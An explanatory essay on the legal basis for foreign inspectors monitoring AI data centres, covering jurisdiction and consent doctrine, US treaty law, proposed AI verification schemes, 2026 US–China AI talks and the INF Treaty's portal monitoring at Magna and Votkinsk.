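# Legal authority for foreign inspection and monitoring of AI systems on national territory

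## Territory, consent and domestic law

Foreign inspection of AI systems means that officials of another state, or of an international body, examine the AI computers and models inside a country. They might visit a data centre or leave monitoring equipment behind, such as cameras, seals or chip features that report abroad between visits. Their government might also run its own computers in the country. An agreement to limit AI would probably need such inspection, because a rival has little reason to trust a government's promise to cap its training runs if it cannot check. Arms controllers use the term "verification" for checking whether a party keeps an agreement. The host state is the state where verification takes place.

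A visit by foreign inspectors must comply with both international law, which governs what one state may do on another's territory, and the host state's own law, which governs what its government can require a company to accept.

### Why a foreign official needs permission

The modern rule comes from the Lotus case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt collided on the high seas off Lesbos, and eight people from the collier died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison for manslaughter. France protested that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent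 Court, which found for Turkey.

In reaching that result, the judges also set a limit that has remained more widely accepted than the rest of the judgment. A state may not exercise any form of official power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. *Investigative Jurisdiction* (Shurson, 2025) still treats this as the classic statement of the rule. Turkey had complied, since its own police arrested Demons in a Turkish port and a Turkish court tried him. Sending officers to Marseille to arrest him without such permission would have broken the rule.

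Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, gives the usual American definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law through courts and tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. States have considerable room to prescribe for events abroad but almost none to enforce there. A government may pass a law about AI models trained in another country, and may fine the developer's local subsidiary under it, but it may not send officials to the developer's home country to inspect the training logs.

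Serdy (2026) defends the Lotus judgment but reports that international lawyers almost universally disapprove of it. Critics mostly attack the broad idea that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and states reversed the ruling on ship collisions in treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982. Neither the criticism nor the treaties affect the judgment's bar on official acts on foreign soil. Shurson quotes the jurist James Crawford's version of this rule, which requires a treaty or other consent for police and tax investigations, summonses and orders for documents. An inspector who demands a data centre's records is doing much the same thing as a tax investigator.

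The rule has begun to weaken for remote access. Belgian courts have ordered an American service provider to hand over data or pay penalties. In 2019 Norway's Supreme Court let police who had searched the music company Tidal download its files from servers abroad, because the company and its staff were in Norway. Shurson regards an order to produce data as an exercise of enforcement power, but would allow a limited form of it across borders on four conditions. The investigating state must have jurisdiction to prosecute the crime, have jurisdiction over the provider, seek only digital evidence, and not violate another state's sovereignty or the data subject's rights. Verification of an AI agreement would usually not meet the first condition, because it is not a criminal investigation. Even on this fairly permissive view, a state that wants readings from inside a foreign data centre needs the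 host state's agreement.

### What permission looks like

Consent turns an unlawful visit into a lawful one. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, states the principle in its 2001 *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*: if a state validly consents to another state's conduct, that conduct does not wrong it, so long as the conduct stays within the limits of the consent. The Commission's everyday examples include placing facilities on a state's territory and conducting official inquiries there, which are roughly the two things AI verification would involve. The limits matter as much as the consent. An inspector whom the host has admitted to count chips, and who copies model weights instead, is back to acting unlawfully. (The main way round consent is the UN Security Council, which can order a state to accept inspectors,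 as it did with Iraq.)

Permission comes in several forms, which differ in how hard they are to withdraw. A treaty gives the inspecting side a legal claim that lasts until the treaty ends or the host lawfully leaves it. An executive agreement, which in American usage is a binding agreement that the President makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, gives the same claim. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that "treaty" in international law covers any binding agreement, and that domestic law draws the finer distinctions between kinds of agreement.

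A non-binding understanding can make an inspection visit lawful, because the host state has agreed to the visit, but the inspectors have no legal complaint if the host later changes its mind.

An exporting state can also deal with the company directly, by requiring a buyer of AI chips to admit officials for an end-use check as a condition of the export licence. In an end-use check, officials visit to confirm where the chips are and what they are being used for. The buyer has a reason to comply because refusing could put its next shipment at risk. The condition does not bind the buyer's government, so the officials still need that government's permission to work on its territory.

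A data-centre owner can agree by contract to admit a foreign auditor and settle the terms of access, confidentiality and liability, but cannot consent on the host state's behalf to the exercise of foreign public power. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, for example, punishes anyone who, without authorisation, carries out an act for a foreign state on Swiss soil that belongs to a public authority. Hiring a private firm to carry out the inspection would not obviously avoid such a law.

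### Three questions at the gate

Whether an inspector can lawfully bring instruments into a privately owned data centre depends on three independent questions.

An inspection depends on the host state's goodwill unless the inspecting body has a right of access against that state. If it has that right, a refusal puts the host in breach, and the other parties can protest, suspend their own performance or take the matter to whatever tribunal the agreement provides.

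The owner of a site is not a party to the treaty, so officials who want to admit foreign inspectors over the owner's objection need a statute, a court order or some other authority that domestic law recognises. Even if the owner consents, secrecy law may forbid cooperation, as Chinese law long did for audit firms that American inspectors wanted to examine.

Inspectors need legal status and immunities. They need visas, and some assurance that the local police will not arrest them, that a court will not order them to hand over their notes, that customs will not dismantle their instruments, and that the owner will not sue them for trespass.

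Immunity is a form of consent by the host state. The American Society of International Law traces the American doctrine of foreign sovereign immunity to The Schooner Exchange, an 1812 Supreme Court decision about a friendly state's warship in an American port. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the United States had tacitly agreed to waive the jurisdiction it would normally have over anything in its territory. Long custom protects warships and ambassadors, but protection is much less certain for an engineer visiting to inspect AI systems, so negotiators write it into the agreement, often borrowing from diplomatic law. Under such terms, nobody may detain the inspector or open the inspector's papers, and no court may hear a claim over acts done in the course of duty.

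Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the US President can issue an executive order giving an international organisation and its staff, including inspectors, immunity for official acts. The United States must take part in the organisation under a treaty or with authority from Congress, so a new AI inspectorate that rested only on an understanding between leaders would probably not qualify. Immunity may also leave an AI system's owner with no one to sue if a trade secret leaks.

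### A duty abroad without power at home

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), though not about inspection, clearly illustrates the gap between a state's duty and its domestic power. The United States had joined a treaty requiring authorities to tell detained foreigners of their right to have their consulate notified. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that American authorities had failed to do this for 51 named Mexicans, and that each was entitled to a review of his conviction and sentence. One of them, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush accepted the obligation and issued a memorandum directing state courts to carry out the judgment. The Texas court refused because Medellín had raised the issue too late under state law.

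The Supreme Court sided with Texas. The majority accepted that the United States owed Mexico the reviews. But the UN Charter says each member "undertakes" to comply with the international court's decisions, and the majority read that word as a promise of future action by the political branches, not as law that American courts could enforce directly. Congress had passed no statute to carry out the promise, and the President could not do so alone, because turning an international duty of this kind into domestic law is Congress's job. Texas executed Medellín that August, while the United States was still bound by its duty to Mexico.

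The decision depended on the distinction between self-executing and non-self-executing treaty provisions, which matters for any inspection agreement. A self-executing provision becomes enforceable federal law when the United States ratifies the treaty. A non-self-executing provision creates a duty toward the other parties, but courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes implementing legislation, a statute that gives officials the powers to carry out the agreement. To tell which kind a provision is, courts look at its wording and at whether the Senate attached a statement on the point when it consented to the treaty. A clause in which each party "undertakes to permit" inspections resembles the one on which Medellín lost, so courts might find it non-self-executing.

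Some provisions seem to need legislation from Congress however they are worded. Mulligan collects lower-court decisions holding that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, create crimes or raise taxes. An inspection scheme that fined uncooperative owners, or paid for teams to escort foreign inspectors, would run into these limits. Until Congress acted, existing law, including trespass law, would still apply, and the United States could be in breach of its obligations to its treaty partners. No court has settled whether Congress must act. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain, while James Madison argued that it was free to deliberate.

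### How the United States makes agreements

The Constitution describes only one procedure for making international agreements. Under Article II, the President negotiates a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate consents, and the President ratifies it. The Senate can attach reservations and other conditions, and the President must accept them or give up the treaty.

Most agreements take another path. By the estimates Mulligan cites, more than nine in ten are executive agreements of some sort:

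- A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which both houses pass before or after the negotiation. The North American Free Trade Agreement is the familiar example.
- An executive agreement under a treaty draws on authority that the Senate has already given. The Supreme Court upheld one in 1957 that settled who could try American soldiers in Japan.
- A sole executive agreement relies on the President's own constitutional powers. The Court has accepted such agreements mainly for settling claims with foreign governments.

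Below these sit non-binding instruments, which change no one's legal rights but can carry a lot of political weight.

The legal form of an AI agreement matters mainly because it affects officials' inspection powers under domestic law. A congressional-executive agreement has a practical advantage because the statute approving it can also grant those powers. A treaty may need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then a separate act of both houses. A sole executive agreement could plausibly admit foreign inspectors to a federal laboratory, subject to secrecy laws, because the government controls the premises. At a private data centre, it would add little to the powers officials already had.

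Custom and statute also narrow the president's choice between a treaty and other forms of agreement. Presidents have usually submitted arms-control agreements as treaties, though both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons with the Soviet Union through legislation. Section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code generally bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or further legislation. This might well cover a cap on military AI, but it is less clear whether it covers a cap on commercial training runs, and the courts may never settle the matter. In 2001, a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have been a treaty, holding that the question was political.

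Congress must at least be told about these agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the executive agreements that had entered into force. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes a 2022 amendment that widened this duty. The department must now report each month on agreements finalised the month before, including the text of each and the legal authority for it. It must also report "qualifying" non-binding instruments, which are those that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. One such request, in April 2025, led to the disclosure of the diplomatic notes on the detention in El Salvador of people removed from the United States.

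The reporting duty has a large exemption for non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and an understanding about monitoring AI could plausibly be one of these. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, cites legal scholars to whom the Defense Department disclosed more than 6,000 non-binding agreements after they sued for records. Nixon writes for the Cato Institute, which favours tighter congressional control, but the compliance figures come from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Of 311 unclassified agreements and instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third reached Congress late, including one that arrived almost five months after the government had concluded it. The reports only notify Congress, which has no vote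 under the Act.

### The constitution above the treaty

Implementing legislation cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids, because treaties and statutes are both subordinate to it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in Reid v. Covert. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A US military court tried her without a civilian jury, and the government defended its jurisdiction partly by citing an executive agreement with Britain. The Court set her free. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that no agreement with a foreign nation can release Congress or the President from the Constitution's limits. Two more justices agreed with the result only for capital cases, so Black's opinion lacked a majority. His statement about treaties has nonetheless become the accepted rule.

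The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which requires compensation when government takes private property, therefore apply to foreign inspections. Congress had to work out in detail when and how a search needs a warrant for chemical-weapons inspections. The Senate sometimes addresses constitutional limits when it consents to a treaty. Its consent to a 1999 food aid convention included a proviso that nothing in the convention required or authorised action that the Constitution prohibits.

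Later legislation can also override an agreement in domestic law. A self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, and Ryngaert notes that an act of Congress can supersede international law inside the United States even where it puts the country in breach of its international obligations. International law does not accept a conflict with domestic law as an excuse for a breach, so a host state that fears a constitutional conflict does better to write an exception into the agreement than to plead the conflict afterwards.

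Other constitutions pose similar obstacles. Article 59 of Germany's Basic Law requires the federal legislature to approve by statute any treaty that governs the country's political relations or touches on matters of federal legislation. Such a treaty then ranks with ordinary federal law, below the Basic Law. France places ratified treaties above its statutes but below its constitution, and if the Constitutional Council finds a conflict, France must amend the constitution before it can ratify. This happened in 1999 with the treaty founding the International Criminal Court. The Council objected, among other things, to a clause that let the court's prosecutor interview willing witnesses and examine public places on French soil without French judicial authorities present. It found that this infringed national sovereignty even though the prosecutor could not compel anyone, and France amended its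 constitution that summer.

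## What proposed AI agreements would require on national territory

The most demanding proposal for an AI agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete draft text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that such AI, built with today's methods, would cause human extinction.

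Other researchers have concentrated on how to check compliance with a rule, whatever the rule is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six methods of finding out what large numbers of AI chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a July 2025 report from Oxford, works out which kinds of agreement states could verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum released in November, looks at what the two leading AI powers could do together.

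Most of the monitoring in these proposals would apply to chips, which are physical objects that must be kept in some country. Data and algorithms are much harder to locate.

### From company records to a neutral data centre

The least intrusive requirement is access to the records of cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. These records show which customer used how many chips and for how long. They can reveal a job big enough to be a banned training run, but usually not what the customer was computing, and an inspector who sees only records has to trust the company that wrote them. The records also contain customers' names and the timing of commercial projects. The host country's own regulator could collect them and pass on a summary, so no foreign official would need to enter the country.

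Counting chips gives a firmer limit. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state would have 120 days to give a joint technical body a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. The register would include locations and serial numbers, and the state would update it every 90 days. An inspector who knows how many chips there are and how fast they run can calculate the most work they could have done. By the authors' arithmetic, 16 H100s at half their peak speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the draft requires monitoring of a training run. They need two years to reach 10²⁴, the point at which it bans the run. A register like this is also a map of the country's computing capacity, which would interest a military planner. (Chips that report their own location could replace some of the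 counting.)

Inspectors can use cameras and seals to check whether anything has changed between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a cabinet, and footage shows whether chips left the hall. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material isn't used for weapons, has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Neither device reveals what a chip is computing. But cameras also record staff, building layout and repairs, which may be enough for a rival to judge how well the site is running.

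To learn about the computation itself, inspectors need equipment in or near the chips. Baker and colleagues describe three versions:

- Security features inside a chip could log traces of its activity. This gives the most detail, but the inspecting state has to trust whoever made the chip.
- Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange and look for discrepancies with the work that the operator declared.
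- Sensors could measure electricity use, from which inspectors estimate how much computing took place. The declared jobs should add up to that total, and re-running some of them on a trusted computer shows whether the declarations are true.

Traffic between chips can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, because training requires much more traffic with 2025 methods. But the same traffic can carry the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so a badly designed tap would make the model easy to steal. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the device. Even so, they expect a determined state could get around all three versions until engineers make substantial progress.

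Inspectors visiting a declared data centre can count chips, check seals and make sure that nobody has bypassed a sensor. But without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer learns "essentially nothing" about its calculations, according to Harack and colleagues' report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Scher and colleagues would give visiting inspectors a much larger role. A training run between the two thresholds could start only after American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, had approved it in writing. The joint technical body would also see all the training code and data. Nobody could carry data out of the building, but inspectors could remember what they had read, and training code is among an AI company's most closely guarded secrets.

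A state that wanted to cheat would presumably do it elsewhere, so the draft provides for challenge inspections, in which one party asks to search a site where it suspects a breach. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No party would have to accept more than 20 such searches a year. Because three eight-chip servers in one building exceed the 16-chip limit, the suspected site could be a university department or a rented office. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, but would need help from the host's own authorities to find smaller ones. A search also exposes whatever else goes on in the building, which could be the more serious loss of secrecy at a military site.

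Hardware monitoring can miss research that needs few chips, such as work on more efficient algorithms. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, perhaps with representatives of the researcher's own government present, and would place auditors inside some organisations. Inconsistent answers may expose a hidden project, though Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how well the people involved can lie. Interviews could also reveal unpublished methods, and many researchers owe their employers confidentiality. The draft would void any contract term that stopped people from reporting violations.

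Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, a facility that both sides have verified and that can run calculations without revealing their inputs. Instead of admitting inspectors, the host state would send material from a monitored site to the centre, where machines would check it against the rules and release only the result. If all went well, the inspecting state would learn only whether a training run had complied. However, each side would be entrusting its most valuable code and data to a facility that its rival had helped to design, so a single hidden flaw could expose more than years of site visits. The location also raises legal problems. A centre on one party's soil would probably need permanent staff from the other, and if it were in a third country, the host state's secrecy and export laws would have to let the material leave.

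### Legal powers that the proposals assume

How much power a government needs over its own companies depends a good deal on the size of the smallest data centre the agreement covers. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which should involve fairly few owners. Harack and colleagues deliberately make worst-case assumptions, including that developers will learn to split training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their monitoring has to reach small sites too. An agreement with a 16-chip limit would cover even smaller sites.

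Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, each state would have to pass whatever statutes it needed to penalise banned research. For industry, they point to the 1998 act that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States. They also suggest that Washington could gather chips into monitored facilities through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership. As precedents for permanent monitoring, they cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two inspectors at each American commercial nuclear plant, and the federal inspectors in slaughterhouses. But those inspectors are American officials working under American statutes, so these examples establish only that a company may have to accept a resident inspector, not that the inspector could be Chinese.

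The draft also weakens its challenge inspections by requiring an Executive Council to approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto a search of its own territory. Article X of the version accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority and sends staff of an international agency. On a council of more than two members, the others could then outvote the host. Both versions allow 24 hours, which would leave the U.S. government very little time to get a warrant if the building's owner objected.

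One monitoring method on the draft's list goes beyond inspection. Chips could contain features that let the Executive Council switch them off if it could not verify compliance. A foreign government would then share control over a private company's equipment. Baker and colleagues are wary of monitoring tools that can also be used for enforcement, and would require several parties to approve any such use.

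In their summary, Baker and colleagues single out technical and organisational obstacles, such as designing secure taps and paying for trials, but not the legal authority to install a tap in a private company's building. That authority could matter a great deal, because they also note that other parties might presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. A government whose own courts had blocked an inspection would look much like one that was hiding a violation.

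Harack and colleagues call the state under inspection the "Prover" because it has to demonstrate compliance. The term fits most easily where the state controls the data centres. In the United States most are private, and the government can show a foreign inspector only what domestic law lets it obtain. Shih and colleagues divide verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and are fairly tentative about all three. They expect that finding workable arrangements will require engagement with public authorities and industry, so they treat domestic cooperation as something governments still have to secure.

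Monitoring may also have to cover more than training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so their agreement could leave ordinary use mostly alone. By July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies were asking the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. If running a model can itself amount to AI research, inspectors will want to know what people are asking models to do. The data centre's customers, as well as its owner, would then have privacy objections.

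### Whose inspectors

Past treaties offer some guide to who would carry out inspections under an AI agreement. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper distinguishes three models: states can inspect each other, an agreement can create its own inspectorate, or the parties can delegate inspections to an existing organisation.

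Under bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other 95% of the time. Inspectors come from an institution only 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% under multilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a mostly practical explanation: two countries can organise mutual visits, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The figures show which arrangements negotiators chose, but not how well they worked. The treaties average three mechanisms each, so a few treaties with many inspection mechanisms may also account for a good part of the pattern.

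If a US–China agreement followed the usual practice in bilateral agreements, Chinese officials would visit American data centres and American officials would visit Chinese ones. The Chinese officials would be harder to protect under American law than the staff of an international body, because the 1945 immunities act covers only international organisations. The agreement or a new statute would have to grant them immunity.

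Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with "national technical means", such as satellites and signals intelligence, come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. A state that signs such a clause accepts that the other side will monitor it from outside, which requires no visas or search powers.

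Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for AI. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of things such as power grids and chip exports, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. Anomalies in computing data would trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have tended not to request them against a violator with a powerful patron. Automatic triggering is nearly the opposite of Scher and colleagues' consensus rule, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept it for its own territory.

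Staffing might also trouble a host state. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who has spent two years reading one company's training code would be an attractive hire for a competitor.

### Better monitoring, better spying

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

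Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects a worse form of the same conflict over AI. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. The scheme assumes that national laws are in place requiring AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records.

Inspection is difficult partly because one AI cluster can serve several purposes. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with civilian industry, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may handle commercial products one day and intelligence analysis the next. To check whether a run stayed below the limit, an inspector may ask how many chips were used, how they were connected and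 what network traffic they carried. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

Daley also argues that technical progress does not necessarily help, because software that is good at spotting a banned training run will also be good at drawing other conclusions from the same data. A series of reports that state only whether a laboratory is complying may reveal how often it runs experiments, and outages suggest how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, even narrow reports could reveal when the next model is due. The host's rival can also store the data and analyze it again later with better AI.

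He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads the host to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

Privacy-preserving computation gives advocates of verification a serious reply to concerns about confidentiality. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other party the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data, without revealing the data itself. A Chinese inspector could in principle confirm that an American training run had stayed under the limit without reading its code. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches a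 system of this kind that engineers could fit to existing data centres.

Some of the necessary technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this good enough today for checks on low-sensitivity work at limited scale, but expects that checks on the most sensitive computations would first require serious investment in data-centre security. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

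Daley accepts that a well-specified proof can, under stated assumptions, limit what its own transcript reveals. He wants every monitoring channel to meet a test he calls filterability, which requires that the host be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that achieving this against a hostile state is still conjecture. Cryptography also cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining the answers with what it knows from elsewhere.

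The reply seems strong against theft of code and weights, but much weaker against inference from timing and quantity. For now, someone would probably still have to enter the site, because somebody has to confirm that the trusted device is connected to all the chips and that nobody has tampered with it. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that owners could evade remote checks if inspectors did not know where the chips were. The inspecting state still has to ask the host for permission, though cryptography may make the host more willing to grant it.

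### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch talks between their governments on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that after the summit Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington had issued no matching statement. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

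The September summit in Washington produced more definite commitments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as excerpted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the two countries had established an SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry announced the same two items, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry said it respected the American wording but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account that Xi seemed to like the term. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White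 House also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that differ in emphasis. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a market-news report that does not define it, so the phrase is weak evidence of any specific commitment. The report also mentions that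 Washington tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

According to these accounts, nothing the leaders announced at the three meetings allows either government to send inspectors to the other's territory, install equipment there or demand a company's records. The incident channel would let one country tell the other about an accident, but the country notified would have no right to verify the report on site. The leaders announced no way to verify even the rule on military decisions, the most concrete of the reported commitments. IFP has urged Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with Beijing.

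## Soviet inspectors in Utah and American inspectors in Votkinsk, 1988–2001

The United States has let a rival's inspectors live near a private American factory and watch it around the clock. On 2 July 1988, 22 Soviet inspectors landed at Salt Lake City to begin watching the gates of a plant in nearby Magna, where the Hercules company had made motors for nuclear missiles. The same day, 24 Americans arrived to do the same outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors in place for 13 years.

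The inspectors were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could still assemble a longer-range missile, the SS-25, at Votkinsk, but it looked a lot like the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Joseph Harahan's official history of the inspections, describes the problem. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, but nobody could see that difference from outside a sealed canister.

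The United States in particular wanted a permanent post at the gate, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. In return, the Soviet Union got a post at the Hercules plant in Magna. Hercules had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile there in June 1987, but the plant still made other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week.

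### From the treaty to the factory gate

Article XI of the treaty, as printed in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), names both plants. Each host "shall ensure" that the other side can set up a permanent monitoring system within six months. This wording is firmer than the "undertakes" on which Medellín lost, but it bound only the governments, not Hercules. The right to monitor would lapse if, after the second year, neither country assembled missiles like the SS-25 for 12 consecutive months.

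An inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set the rules for choosing inspectors and for their conduct. Each government drew up a list of up to 200 proposed resident monitors, and the other had 20 days to reject any of them. Inspectors had to obey local law. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure and with permission from their escorts, who included representatives of the plant. Inspectors could disclose what they learned only with permission from their own government. This rule might have stopped a Soviet inspector from selling a Hercules manufacturing secret to a competitor, but not from reporting it to Moscow.

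An annex to the protocol gave inspectors much the same status as diplomats, with protection from arrest and searches and immunity from lawsuits. The inspectors' own government could waive the immunity if it thought justice required this and the treaty would not suffer. If a host suspected abuse, its remedy under the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* was to consult the other government.

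The Senate gave its consent on 27 May 1988, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June. Because the protocol was an integral part of the treaty, the senators approved the immunities and the equipment rules along with the ban on missiles. The inspectors needed the immunities because they were employees of a foreign state, whom the 1945 immunities act did not cover.

Many of the missiles stood on the territory of the superpowers' allies, such as Britain, Italy and West Germany, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections there also required those countries' consent.

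### How Hercules came to cooperate

The United States now had to give the Soviet Union access to the edge of a site it did not own. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the government set up in January 1988, was responsible for arranging this. It sent a naval officer, James Szatkowski, to Magna with a small staff that included contract specialists and security people. They worked with Hercules to put a nine-foot double fence, two miles long, around the 185-acre site. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security. The government built a single road, and anything large enough to hold a missile had to leave by it.

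General Roland Lajoie, the agency's director, visited a week before the Soviet team was due and praised Hercules for its "cooperation", which had followed a difficult start. Harahan's account of the preparations, on the Federation of American Scientists website, cites no statute or contract clause that required Hercules to take part. It is unclear whether the company could have refused.

Hercules had good commercial reasons to agree. It made rocket motors for the American military, and blocking the treaty would have antagonized its customer. The government could already use its contracts with Hercules to pay for changes and set security rules.

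American law lets a contractor accept inspection as part of a government contract. In Zap v. United States (1946), an engineer working for the Navy had agreed to open his accounts to the government, and the Supreme Court held that he had given up his claim to keep them private. (The Court vacated the judgment a year later on another ground.) A similar clause could plausibly let foreign inspectors, with American escorts, into a defence contractor's plant. However, a company can waive only its own rights. A cloud provider that runs servers for the Pentagon could agree to an inspection of those servers, but its agreement would not waive the rights of commercial customers whose data is held in the same building.

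State and local officials appear in the record mainly as hosts. Representatives of the governor and the city met the Soviet team at the airport. For permanent housing, the federal government offered the inspectors a $1.6 million apartment complex in West Jordan with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The treaty required the Soviet side to pay for the housing. Service clubs and business groups invited inspectors to speak, and the Soviet team chief decided which invitations to accept. The rules barred inspectors from visiting private homes.

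### Foreign machines at a missile plant

The inspecting side supplied its own monitoring equipment and had the right to install, repair and replace it. The host provided electricity, concrete, site preparation and at least two telephone lines at the inspecting side's expense. Once the equipment was in place, the host could not interfere with it or keep the inspectors away from it. The inspectors' buildings were all outside the plant's fence.

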